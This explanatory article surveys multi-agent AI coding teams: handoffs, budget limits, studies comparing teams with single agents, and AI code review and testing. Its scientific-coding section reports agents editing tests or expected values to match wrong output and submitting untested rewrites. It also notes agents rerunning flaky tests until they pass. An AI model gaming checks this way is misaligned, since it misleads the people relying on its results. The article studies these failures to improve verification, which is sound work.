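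Several changes explain the improvement, though Cursor did not test them separately. Planners now make design decisions themselves and must ensure that no two branches of the work decide the same question. They record decisions in shared documents. Code that depends on a decision links to it, and the compiler checks the link. When a file grows too large, the system blocks new commits to it until an agent splits it.

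Cursor also reversed its January conclusion that workers seemed able to handle conflicts themselves. Lin now reports that they tend to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own, and a neutral agent resolves conflicts instead. This agent resembles the integrator that Cursor removed, but it acts only when two changes conflict, so other work does not have to wait for it.

### What a handoff loses

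Cursor's workers do not talk to one another, so the planner depends on what they write when they finish. A short handoff such as "reset page finished, tests pass" leaves out most of what the coder learned. Perhaps the coder first kept the reset links in the server's memory, found that they vanished whenever the server restarted, and moved them to the database. If the handoff does not mention this, a later agent may move them back to memory to make the site faster.

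A structured handoff has a place for this kind of information. Cursor's handoffs include what the worker did, its findings and concerns, and any departures from the task. Osmani describes a simpler version for a small bookmarks site. One agent built the database, another built the input rules, and each wrote a report. A third agent read both reports before building the part that connects the database and the rules. Direct messages can be equally precise. In another demonstration, one agent sent another the exact address of a search function and the format of its results.

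A missing fact can be impossible to recover by reasoning. Heng gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 40 logs in which three teams kept changing and undoing a shared setting, and asked for the setting's current value. The model was right every time when it could see the last event. When that event was hidden, three values were equally possible, and the model got between 12 and 17 right, depending on how long it reasoned. A planner working with a verifier got 13, no better than guessing. Adding one sentence that stated the current value brought the score back to 40.

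Models do not always notice when information is missing. In a companion study, when an event was hidden from Claude Haiku 5.5, the model gave the value from before the event in 76 of 80 cases, as if the event had changed nothing. An agent writing a handoff should therefore state what it did not check and which version of each file it read.

### When each part is right and the whole is wrong

Heng's paper is mainly about teams whose agents each act sensibly on what they can see but together break a rule. One experiment used a task from TeamBench, the benchmark with a separate planner, executor and verifier. The task limited the whole team to 20 commands. Each agent had good reasons for the commands it ran, but together they ran about three times the limit.

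The ordinary team exceeded its budget of twenty commands in all five runs. When the agents were shown the running total, they still went over in four out of five. When the software around the agents kept the count and blocked the twenty-first command, no run went over, and average progress on the task did not fall. Five runs per version is a small sample, but the problem is easy to explain. If ten commands remain, two agents can each check that there is room for six, and together they will run twelve. Giving each agent a fixed share of the budget also worked, although one agent then cannot use what another has left over. Appointing an orchestrator is not enough if it is another model with a partial view, because whatever enforces the limit must be able to block commands.

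A fault can also get past checks on every handoff. In Heng's example, three agents record the length of the same beam. The first works in metres and passes the length on in millimetres, the second converts it to inches, and the third converts it back to metres. The second divides by 25 instead of 25.4, which looks plausible on its own. But a 1-metre beam comes back as 1.016 metres, so no single length fits all three records.

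Checks between pairs of agents are enough when the connections form a tree, with no loops. A centralised team is a tree if the orchestrator holds all the shared facts. Peers form loops when they share facts directly. For conversions like those in the beam example, the number of loops to check is the number of links minus the number of agents, plus one. If every pair shares a conversion, there are 6 loops to check for 5 agents and 171 for 20. A program can check these loops quickly, but no pair of agents will find the fault by comparing their facts.

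Heng tested this on 40 tasks that involved matching categories across several databases. Agents that each saw only part of the material left hidden contradictions in nine of the tasks, and checks between pairs caught none of them. A check of the whole network removed all nine, but the repairs made the matches less accurate. An agent that saw all the material left no contradictions, so dividing the material had created the problem.

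The paper also gives a test for whether two agents can safely work in parallel. Neither may change anything the other reads or changes. The password-reset planner and content writer fail this test because of the time limit. The writer could wait until the limit is final, which takes longer, or draft the email now and have the software check the limit again before release. The simplest solution may be to leave the number out of the email.

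### The largest teams so far

A rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, used 64 instances of a prerelease version of Anthropic's Fable 5. The work took 11 days, cost roughly $165,000 and produced over a million lines of code, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*.

OpenAI used a far larger team to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes separate groups of agents that worked on different versions of the problem and could communicate only within their own group. OpenAI later used its coding agent, Codex, to collect each group's most useful ideas and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once and took about 88 hours from the first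 launch. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios's *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

Ten thousand agents form almost 50 million pairs. The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages, so most pairs cannot have exchanged a private message. OpenAI's account does not explain how agents within a group chose whom to contact or which messages to read.

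The team also had an advantage that most software projects lack, because a program can check a complete mathematical proof even if the work behind it was disorderly. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in the language of one such program, Lean, and verify it.

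## When a team does better than a single agent

A team uses more computation than a single agent and loses information in handoffs, so it needs a benefit that outweighs both. One possible benefit is that agents catch each other's mistakes before they spread.

### A ten-step example

Suppose a job has ten steps, an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, and one wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If a check after each step catches 80% of errors and the agent repairs all of those errors, the error rate per step falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

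This assumes that errors at different steps are independent, but a misread requirement can spoil six steps at once. It also assumes that every repair works and that the check never causes harm. If false alarms led the agent to break 1% of its correct steps, the job would succeed 82% of the time. If it broke about 4%, the check would not improve the success rate.

In the calculation, a single agent that runs a test after each step gains just as much as a team if the test catches the same 80% of errors. The case for a team therefore has to come from experiments that compare teams with single agents.

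### One agent against four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a separate study from TeamBench, makes the broadest comparison. Its 2026 revision covers 260 configurations, each combining a model, a benchmark and either a single agent or a team using one of the four communication patterns: independent, centralised, decentralised or hybrid. The teams had three working agents, plus an orchestrator in the centralised pattern. Most of the models date from 2025 and range from the small GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts and tools stayed the same throughout.

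The table shows average success rates, with each team's change relative to the single agent.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
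| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

On financial analysis, the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, a gain of 28 percentage points, or 80.8% in relative terms. Averaged over all the benchmarks and patterns, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

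The records of individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. A question about a merger splits naturally into parts, so one agent can read the news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. A single agent working through the same sources in turn did not search widely enough. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A centralised team divided this task among three agents, but only the work of the agent that did the crafting was necessary. Of the other two, one was given the recipe and one checked an inventory that everyone could already see.

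The independent teams also scored poorly partly because of their design. A program joined the agents' answers without comparing them or taking a vote, so a correct answer had no advantage over a wrong one. Independent attempts can do much better when something picks the best one.

Teams took many more turns (rounds of reasoning and response) than single agents. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns, independent teams 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. The paper's overhead figures of 58% to 515% come from these counts. The paper sometimes calls them message overheads, but independent agents have an overhead of 58% without sending each other any messages.

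The researchers aimed to give every system the same amount of computation, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. The amounts may not have matched closely, because the settings allowed a single agent ten iterations but allowed three centralised workers up to 45 in total. If teams did use more computation, their gains on financial analysis are less impressive and their losses on planning are more striking.

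### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation to predict each configuration's success rate. One part of it concerns the benefit of adding agents, which is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × *b*,

where *b* is the single agent's success rate on a standardised scale. The benefit reaches zero at *b* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. Below that level, the equation predicts that more agents will help. Above it, a single agent leaves so little room for improvement that the costs of coordination exceed the gains.

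The 45% threshold fits the results for financial analysis, bug fixing and Minecraft planning. It fits office tasks less well, because decentralised teams outperformed single agents there even though single agents already succeeded 62.9% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent scored well below 45%, but the success rate of centralised teams was almost a fifth lower than the single agent's.

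The statistical evidence for the threshold is also weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper says that two stricter tests confirm the effect, but the significant results it cites are for a different part of the equation, which shows only that systems do better on tasks that are easy for a single agent. The part that produces the threshold was not significant in either test (p = 0.105 and 0.084).

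Chance could explain some of the pattern on software, where each configuration was tested on only 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5-nano solved one task on its own and seven in a centralised team, while Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 14 on its own and 11 in a team. Three of these four success rates have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. A model that was lucky in its solo run will tend to do worse the next time, with or without teammates, and an unlucky one will tend to do better.

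The equation as a whole is a rough guide, explaining about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A version using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. The full equation did pick the best pattern for 87% of held-out configurations. But when the researchers tried it on GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, it wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best at web browsing for all three.

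The 45% figure is too uncertain to use as a cut-off, but a builder can still apply the idea behind it by measuring how often one agent succeeds before adding others.

### Two measures of error

The same paper has two easily confused measures of how teams amplify errors. **Task-level error** is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. If a single agent fails 50% of its tasks and a team fails 60%, the ratio is 1.2. The paper reports a ratio of about 1.1 to 1.3 for teams. The ratios calculated from its average success rates are slightly lower: 1.18 for independent teams, 1.03 for hybrid, 1.01 for centralised and 0.98 for decentralised.

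**Trace-level amplification** estimates how much extra work coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in each run's record. A single agent scores 1.0, a centralised team 4.4, a hybrid team 5.1, a decentralised team 7.8 and an independent team 17.2. Single agents failed about 53% of tasks on average, and no team could fail even twice as often, so the 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates.

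The trace-level figures are consistent with an orchestrator catching mistakes. Centralised teams left out necessary context in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for single agents. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated rules, had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, compared with 1.8% for centralised teams. However, trace-level amplification did not predict success once the equation included other factors, so it is a poor basis for choosing a design.

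### How much of the gain is extra computation

Anthropic's research system is the best-known early success for teams, and it shows why token budgets matter. In June 2025 Anthropic reported that a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal research test. It also said that its agents typically used about four times as many tokens as a chat and its teams about 15 times as many, which means a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent.

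Anthropic wrote that teams of agents work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic did not publish a comparison between a team and a single agent given the same number of tokens. A team might still be useful even if a single agent performed as well, because searching in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

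A simple way to give one model more computation is to ask it the same question several times and take the most common answer. The model makes each attempt without access to the others, so any improvement comes from sampling alone. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalysed nine studies with this in mind. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average. Five agents that debated reached 71.5%, less than the 74.7% reached by a vote among five separate attempts.

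In the studies that allowed teams to be compared with both a single attempt and repeated sampling, teams beat a single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did not beat repeated sampling. When the baseline was either repeated sampling or a single agent with a matched budget, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of claims about teams, so these figures do not represent the whole field.

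When a question has no small set of answers to vote on, a fairer test is to compare the team with one agent that thinks for longer. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single agent with five team designs, including debates and chains of workers, on questions that require combining several facts. They set equal limits on thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They report that the single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every limit except the smallest, where no system could reason usefully.

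Their results include at least one exception. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 500 tokens, two team designs scored 66.0% on one set of questions and the single agent scored 60.0%. The researchers found that Gemini did not follow token limits reliably and that teams produced more visible reasoning under the same nominal limit, so the comparison may not have been fair.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical reason to expect single agents to win. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single agent can read, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. A message made from *C* can leave out information about the answer but cannot add any, which information theory expresses as

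I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A perfect reader of *C* would therefore do at least as well as a perfect reader of *M*.

The argument has two limits. Real models read long contexts imperfectly, so a worker's summary may be more useful to them than the pages it summarises. The argument also does not cover new evidence. If a worker runs the code and sees an error message, the team has learned something that was not in *C* at the start. A single agent could run the same code, so this favours the team only if the team gathers evidence that the single agent would not.

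A team may fail to combine evidence that is split among its members. In an experiment with the small, older model Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each of five agents part of the information needed to choose among four candidates. After a debate, they chose correctly 18.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. One agent with all the information chose correctly 92.5% of the time.

### Tests on 2026 models

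The strongest evidence for teams at equal budgets comes from long tasks with automatic scoring. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 100 agents 12 hours each on tasks such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing computer-checked proofs. The agents ran on Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model. In one version all 100 worked alone, and in another they formed ten separate teams of ten. Teammates shared notes on a forum and had no roles or manager. In both versions, the automatic scorer picked the best result.

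The ten teams beat the 100 solo agents on 10 of 12 tasks, and their scores were 27% higher on average. On a task to formalise a difficult theorem, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best solo agent scored 19.0. One large team of 100 did worse than ten small teams on all four tasks where the researchers tried it.

Their explanation uses the average score of one attempt, μ, and the spread of scores, σ. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of *N* attempts will on average score about

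μ + *a*σ,

where *a* grows slowly with *N*. It is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, solo agents averaged 52.1 with a spread of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 82. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a spread of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92. The team's higher average is worth more than the extra attempts. One team of 100 gets only a single attempt, and its members tend to copy each other and settle on the same approach.

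Giving one agent more time helped less than adding a second agent. On the network task, a solo agent's average score rose only from 52.0 after six hours to 52.7 after twelve. Two agents that shared notes for six hours, also twelve agent-hours in total, averaged 5.4 points more than one agent did in six hours.

On the three tasks where Wang and colleagues report the comparison, teams with a manager, or orchestrator, scored below both flat teams and solo agents, because the workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could share findings only through it. By contrast, Cursor's browser project made little progress until the company added planners. The results probably differ because the work did. Each of Wang and colleagues' agents could submit a complete solution, and a scorer kept the best one, whereas Cursor's agents had to build different parts of one product that would work together.

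Software projects are closer to Cursor's case. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 tasks, each of which was to recreate a program from its documentation and a working copy whose code they could not read. They used three models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family: Sol, the strongest; Terra; and Luna, which is much cheaper. Teams of Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. The teams also usually took longer, up to 3.8 times as long when the lead agent waited for each worker to finish. Because the teams and the single agent did not have equal budgets, we can't tell from this experiment whether a single agent could have made the same gains with more computation.

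The study helps show where extra agents are worth paying for. When the lead agent used workers only for planning and wrote and tested the code itself, it did as well as a team that used workers at every stage, at half the cost. The planning workers ran the original program in many different ways to learn how it behaved, which is easy to do in parallel. They could also run on a cheaper model. A Sol lead with sixteen Luna planners scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70% less. When the Luna workers wrote code instead, the team did worse than Sol alone and cost more. On a smaller set of tasks that came with a ready-made file structure, there was less to plan, and workers helped most with writing the code.

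A team can improve on a single agent that already has a high success rate, contrary to a strict reading of the 45% threshold. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), a survey of model progress, reports scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1 of 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.9% for its multi-agent mode, which would mean over a quarter fewer failures. Some or all of this gain could come from extra computation. In Kim and colleagues' later tests on web browsing, the best teams also beat single agents with all three newer models, by 6.7% for GPT-5.2 and by about 40% for the two Gemini 3 models.

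The choice of model can matter more than the choice between one agent and several. In Samway and colleagues' experiment, a team with a Terra lead and Luna workers scored 10.3% lower than a single Sol agent. Similarly, Anthropic found in 2025 that upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

The best place for the strongest model in a team depends on which agent does the difficult work. In Samway and colleagues' programming tasks, the lead had to turn the workers' findings into a working program, and a better lead raised scores sharply with the same workers. In Kim and colleagues' web-browsing tests, the workers had to find the answer, and a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers for all three companies' models.

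## Reviewing code by reading it and by running it

An agent can review code by reading it or by running it. Reading, also known as static review, can cover situations that nobody has set up. A reviewer may notice that the password-reset code never marks a link as used, without having to request a link. Running the code shows what it does, but only in the cases that someone tries. It might reveal that the company's email provider blocks the reset messages as spam, which nobody could learn from the code.

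### From first draft to merge

The team that builds Claude Code reviews changes both by reading the code and by running it, and Wang's October 2026 account follows a typical change through all the team's checks. The team considers "did a human read the code?" an imprecise guide to safety and prefers to ask what could go wrong with a change and which check is most likely to catch it.

The coding agent checks its own work before it opens a pull request. It runs the tests, the build (which turns the source code into a working program) and a linter, which flags suspicious or untidy code. The team also asks it to show its results, such as a screenshot to compare with the design. These checks catch a page that crashes or a button that does nothing, but they are weak at catching misunderstandings. For example, if the agent wrongly thinks a link can be reused until it expires, it may write a test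 that uses the link twice and expects both attempts to succeed.

A second agent then reads the change without seeing the coder's working history. It may question the reusable link because it has not read the coder's reasons for allowing it. However, it can miss a fault that depends on a file it never opens, and it cannot tell whether the owner asked for something unusual on purpose.

Once the pull request is open, the team's CI checks the code's style and data types, runs the tests on several platforms, and builds and packages the program. Any failure blocks the merge. CI is good at catching regressions, where a change breaks something that used to work. If the reset page breaks the ordinary login page, an existing test will probably fail. A fault in the reset page itself can get through, because the only tests for it may be the ones the coder has just written.

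Several agents also search the pull request for bugs in parallel. One might follow a reset link from its creation to its use, while another looks for other parts of the site that depend on the changed code. When Anthropic began selling this kind of review in March, it said that large changes got more agents and that an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. The agents had flagged a one-line change that would have broken authentication for one of Anthropic's services, and the engineer said afterwards that they would not have caught the problem themselves. In the software of TrueNAS, a storage system, the agents found an older bug that kept wiping a store of encryption keys, in code next to the change under review.

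Bug-finding agents also raise false alarms, so other agents check each finding and vote on it. Suppose one agent does not open the file that checks the age of reset links, and so reports that the links never expire. A verifier that opens the file can vote against the finding. Voting cannot recover a bug that every bug-finder missed, and it may reject a real one that is hard to understand. The developer paddo (2026) objects in *Claude Reviewing Claude* that the voters may share blind spots because they all run on Claude.

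The reviewer ranks the remaining findings by severity, and this ranking affects which ones people read. In the version that Anthropic sells, a red marker means an important finding, a yellow one a minor point, and a grey one a bug that predates the change, according to Anthropic's documentation. On the Claude Code team, an open finding from this review or from a separate security review blocks the merge. The commercial version doesn't block merges itself, but customers can set up their own CI to do so. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses up to seven specialist reviewers for areas such as security, performance and documentation. A coordinator removes duplicate findings, judges how serious each one is and posts a single comment. The system can also block a merge.

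The findings then go back to the author's agent. Osmani explains that Claude Code fixes the ones it judges valid, and checks comments from another company's review program against the code. Users can also set the reviewer's effort level. At low effort it shows only the findings it is most sure of, and at higher effort it shows more, including doubtful ones.

Acting on a valid review comment can still make the code worse. The AI company Imbue (2026) describes a case where Claude Opus had correctly fixed a colour bug in the web browser qutebrowser, and the fix passed every test. Imbue found that a weaker agent responding to review comments sometimes changes more than the reviewer asked for and breaks working code. Giving that agent gentler instructions reduced the damage. Across Imbue's whole experiment, adding review did not significantly change the average score.

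Each fix is also a new change to review, so reviews can go on for a long time. After the Claude Code pull request that went through more than fifty rounds overnight, the team set a limit. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change, paddo reports. InfoQ mentions a reviewer on the team that spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. A reviewer can keep finding problems in an old codebase almost indefinitely, which may be one reason for such loops.

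Before a change is merged, a queue applies it to the latest version of the shared code and runs the checks again. This can catch two changes that each passed alone but do not work together, if a test covers the combination.

According to paddo, the team also tests the reviewer by turning every past incident into a test case, and it keeps a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the score improves. In the spring, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about worse responses to three changes, one of which contained a caching bug. According to the software company Tenki, Anthropic later ran its reviewer on the pull requests that had introduced the bug, and Opus 4.7 found it once it had the full repository. Past incidents test whether a reviewer can find known bugs, but a team also needs harmless changes in its test set to count false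 alarms.

### The fall in reverts

From June to September 2026, the number of pull requests merged into Claude Code more than doubled, while the share the team had to revert, or undo, fell by more than 40%. These figures from Wang are good evidence that a team can merge far more code without a larger share of it going visibly wrong.

The number of reverts may still have risen. Suppose the team merged 1,000 pull requests in June and reverted 50 of them, or 5%. If it merged 2,000 in September and the revert rate fell by 40%, to 3%, it reverted 60. The work of dealing with bad changes depends on how many there are and on how much damage each one does.

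Even the fall in the rate may have little to do with review. Anthropic released a new coding model, Opus 5.5, before the end of the period, and a better model makes fewer mistakes. The kinds of changes agents submit may also have shifted. For example, if agents split the same work into twice as many pull requests and the same number turn out badly, the rate halves without any improvement in the code.

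Counting reverts also misses faults that the team handles by switching off a feature or by "fixing forward", which means merging a second change that corrects the first. If agents made quick corrections easier, the team would revert less often even with the same number of faults. September's changes had also had less time than earlier ones to cause trouble when the team published its figures on 15 October.

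A before-and-after comparison cannot separate these causes. To measure the effect of the bug-finding agents, the team could turn them off for a random selection of low-risk pull requests and compare the faults that appear later. The other checks and the model that wrote the code would be the same for both groups.

### What companies count

Yan reports that Cognition's reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request that its coding agent, Devin, submits for review. About 58% of these bugs, or slightly more than one per pull request, are severe, such as logic errors, missed edge cases and security holes. The reviewer often finds new bugs in each round, and Yan notes that this process can take a while.

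Yan attributes much of the reviewer's success to its clean context, partly because a short context avoids context rot. Yan traces context rot to a model's limited number of attention heads, the components that relate parts of its context to one another. Yan's explanation of the reviewer's success is plausible, but Cognition gives no figures for a reviewer that shared the coder's context.

*How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports Anthropic's results for a similar design, in which a separate agent graded Claude's work against a list of criteria. The grader raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points on tasks that involved generating structured files. The gains were largest on the hardest problems. However, the 10-point gain was the best result, and a grader adds computation.

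LinkedIn counts how often developers take its AI code reviewer's advice. Its engineers open tens of thousands of pull requests a week across roughly 10,000 repositories, according to *High-Signal AI Code Review That Adapts to Your Codebase at Scale* (Chen, 2026), a summary of a talk by one of the system's builders. Several agents with different models review a change independently and cross-check their findings (Four Signals, *AI Code Review at Scale*, 2026). Before posting, the system removes suggestions that are cosmetic, irrelevant or out of line with the repository's own practices, as well as those about problems the author has already fixed.

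LinkedIn compared 5,230 review comments from 1,727 pull requests with the merged code to see which suggestions developers used. InfoQ (2026) reports that developers accepted 63.9% of them overall. They accepted all the suggestions about concurrency bugs (faults that appear when several things happen at once), though there may have been only a few. They also accepted 80% of those about logic errors, but only 43.5% of those about restructuring code and 40.6% of those about security. The low rate for security could mean that the reviewer raised many false alarms or that developers put off real problems that were hard to fix.

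The reviewer found issues in 84% of pull requests with more than 1,000 changed lines, with an average of 7.5 issues, and in 31% of those with fewer than 50 changed lines, with an average of 0.5. Engineers at Anthropic marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect, according to the company's March announcement. But an engineer who ignores a useless comment may not bother to mark it as incorrect, and neither acceptance rates nor engineers' marks can show which bugs the reviewer missed.

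### Precision and recall

Researchers measure both kinds of mistake with precision and recall. **Precision** is the share of a reviewer's comments that describe real problems, and **recall** is the share of the real problems that the reviewer finds.

Suppose a pull request contains ten bugs. A cautious reviewer posts eight comments, six of which describe real bugs and two of which are false alarms. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. A more talkative reviewer posts 30 comments and finds eight of the bugs. Its recall is higher, at 80%, but its precision is only 8/30, or 27%, so somebody has to read 22 false alarms.

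The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The cautious reviewer has an F1 score of 67% and the talkative one 40%. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't always suit a team's needs. For a change to a login system, catching the two extra bugs may well be worth 20 more false alarms.

*OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used these measures to compare the researchers' own system, also called OpenCodeReview, with the built-in review commands of Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. OpenCodeReview comes from Alibaba and several universities. The three systems reviewed 200 real pull requests in ten programming languages. Experienced engineers had checked a list of 1,505 review comments on those pull requests, and a language model decided whether each new comment raised the same concern as one on the list.

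OpenCodeReview gives its agents less freedom than an ordinary coding agent has. Fixed rules select the files to review and the checklist for each, so these don't vary between reviews of the same change. A separate agent then reviews each file, and the agents run in parallel. Each agent can look at the rest of the repository through six simple tools, such as a text search that returns at most 100 matches, but it can comment only on its own file. Afterwards a filter removes comments that the changed lines directly contradict.

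The filter receives only those lines and the comments. If a comment depends on another file, the filter keeps it, because the agent that wrote it may have good evidence. This protects real findings but also lets some false alarms through. For example, a false claim that reset links never expire would get through if the code that checks their age was in a different file.

The table shows results for three of the six models that the researchers tried.

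| Model | System | Comments per pull request | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | OpenCodeReview | 4.4 | 33.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 29.9 | 7.2% | 28.9% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | OpenCodeReview | 2.3 | 37.8% | 11.7% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 6.0 | 15.9% | 12.7% | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCodeReview | 3.6 | 32.1% | 15.5% | 21.0% |
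| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 1.3 | 27.8% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

OpenCodeReview had the best F1 score with every model. It also used far fewer tokens than Claude Code, about 385,000 per pull request with Opus 4.6, compared with 5.7 million. Li and colleagues credit the filter for OpenCodeReview's high precision, but the system also differs from the others in its file selection and tools, and the comparison does not separate their effects. In exchange for its higher precision, OpenCodeReview found fewer of the listed problems than Claude Code with all five models that ran in both systems.

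No system found even 30% of them. This may be partly because the list covers more than bugs, and reviewers can reasonably disagree about which lesser points to raise. The models are older than Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, so current reviewers may do better. But upgrading from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 reduced recall in both systems, because the newer model posted far fewer comments.

Claude Code's precision was only 7% to 16%, yet Anthropic reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of findings as incorrect. The benchmark counts a comment as wrong if it matches nothing on the list, even when it describes a real bug that the engineers overlooked, whereas Anthropic counts a comment as wrong only if somebody marks it. The products also differ. The benchmark tested a command that a developer runs, while Anthropic was describing its more expensive team of reviewers. The true share of useful comments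 probably lies between these extremes. A company can estimate its own share by having engineers judge every comment on a random sample of pull requests.

### Tests that are hard to fool

A reviewer that runs the code has to decide what to try. The simplest option is a unit test, which checks one small piece of a program. In the password reset, a unit test might confirm that a function recognises that a link more than thirty minutes old has expired. The test would pass even if the reset page never used that function, in which case expired links would still work. Osmani recommends investing in three other kinds of test.

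An **end-to-end test** uses the whole feature as a customer would. It requests a link, opens it, sets a new password and logs in. When it fails, it can show which step went wrong and provide a screenshot. Osmani would choose this kind if a team could have only one, because the whole feature has to work for the test to pass. However, end-to-end tests are slower than unit tests and more likely to be "flaky", meaning they sometimes fail even though the code works. Agents learn from flaky tests to rerun a failing test until it passes, even when they should be repairing the code.

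A **property test** starts from a rule that must always hold, such as "no link can change a password twice". A program then generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. This helps with cases the coder never imagined, but somebody still has to think of the rule.

A **differential test** gives the same inputs to an old system and its replacement and compares the results. It works well when a company rewrites software that is supposed to behave as before. It would not help with the password reset, because the site had no earlier version of the feature.

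### A coder and a tester

In a coder-tester loop, one agent writes the program and another writes and runs tests for it. The tester reports the failures, the coder fixes them, and the loop continues until the tests pass or the agents reach a limit.

The loop can get stuck if the coder does not learn from its failures. AgentForge, the bug-fixing team built on GPT-4o, allowed up to three repairs, and Kumar and colleagues found little benefit after the second. In six of the 30 failed tasks they examined, the agents kept repeating attempts that did not work.

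Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested the loop with much newer models in November. Their 17 tasks used finite element analysis, which divides an object into many small pieces to predict how it will bend, stretch or vibrate. Such a program can run smoothly and still print believable but wrong numbers. The researchers compared each program's results with those of a correct version that the agents could not see.

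The researchers first asked 15 models to write the programs in a single response, without running anything. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of its attempts correct, and GPT-6 Astra got 82.4% right. They also asked the models to write tests, which had to accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. Astra came first with 82.6%, while Fable, the best at writing programs, scored 49.9%.

Six other models then worked as single agents that could run and test their code before submitting it. They still submitted a wrong program in 249 of the 926 runs that ended in a submission. The researchers used language models to sort the problems with the agents' checks in those wrong runs into six types.

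| Problem | Share of the 249 runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered too few situations | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| The checks were too general | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took properties such as symmetry as proof that the calculation was right |
| The tests shared an error with the program | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same reading to work out the expected answers |
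| The agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its wrong output |
| The agent changed the program after testing it | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna rewrote a formula that had passed and submitted the new version untested |
| The test could hardly fail | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was measuring |

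The shares add up to more than 100% because one run could have several problems. They are approximate because the three models that judged the runs fully agreed on only 104, and GPT-6 Astra decided the rest.

A single agent has particular trouble noticing when its tests share an error with its code, because every result seems to confirm its view. In the password reset example, the test that expects a link to work twice has this problem. A separate tester that reads the specification for itself may understand it correctly, though an ambiguous specification can mislead both agents. It is easier to prevent the coder from changing a test to fit the program, because the team can deny it permission to edit the tests.

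### The results of pairing Fable with Astra

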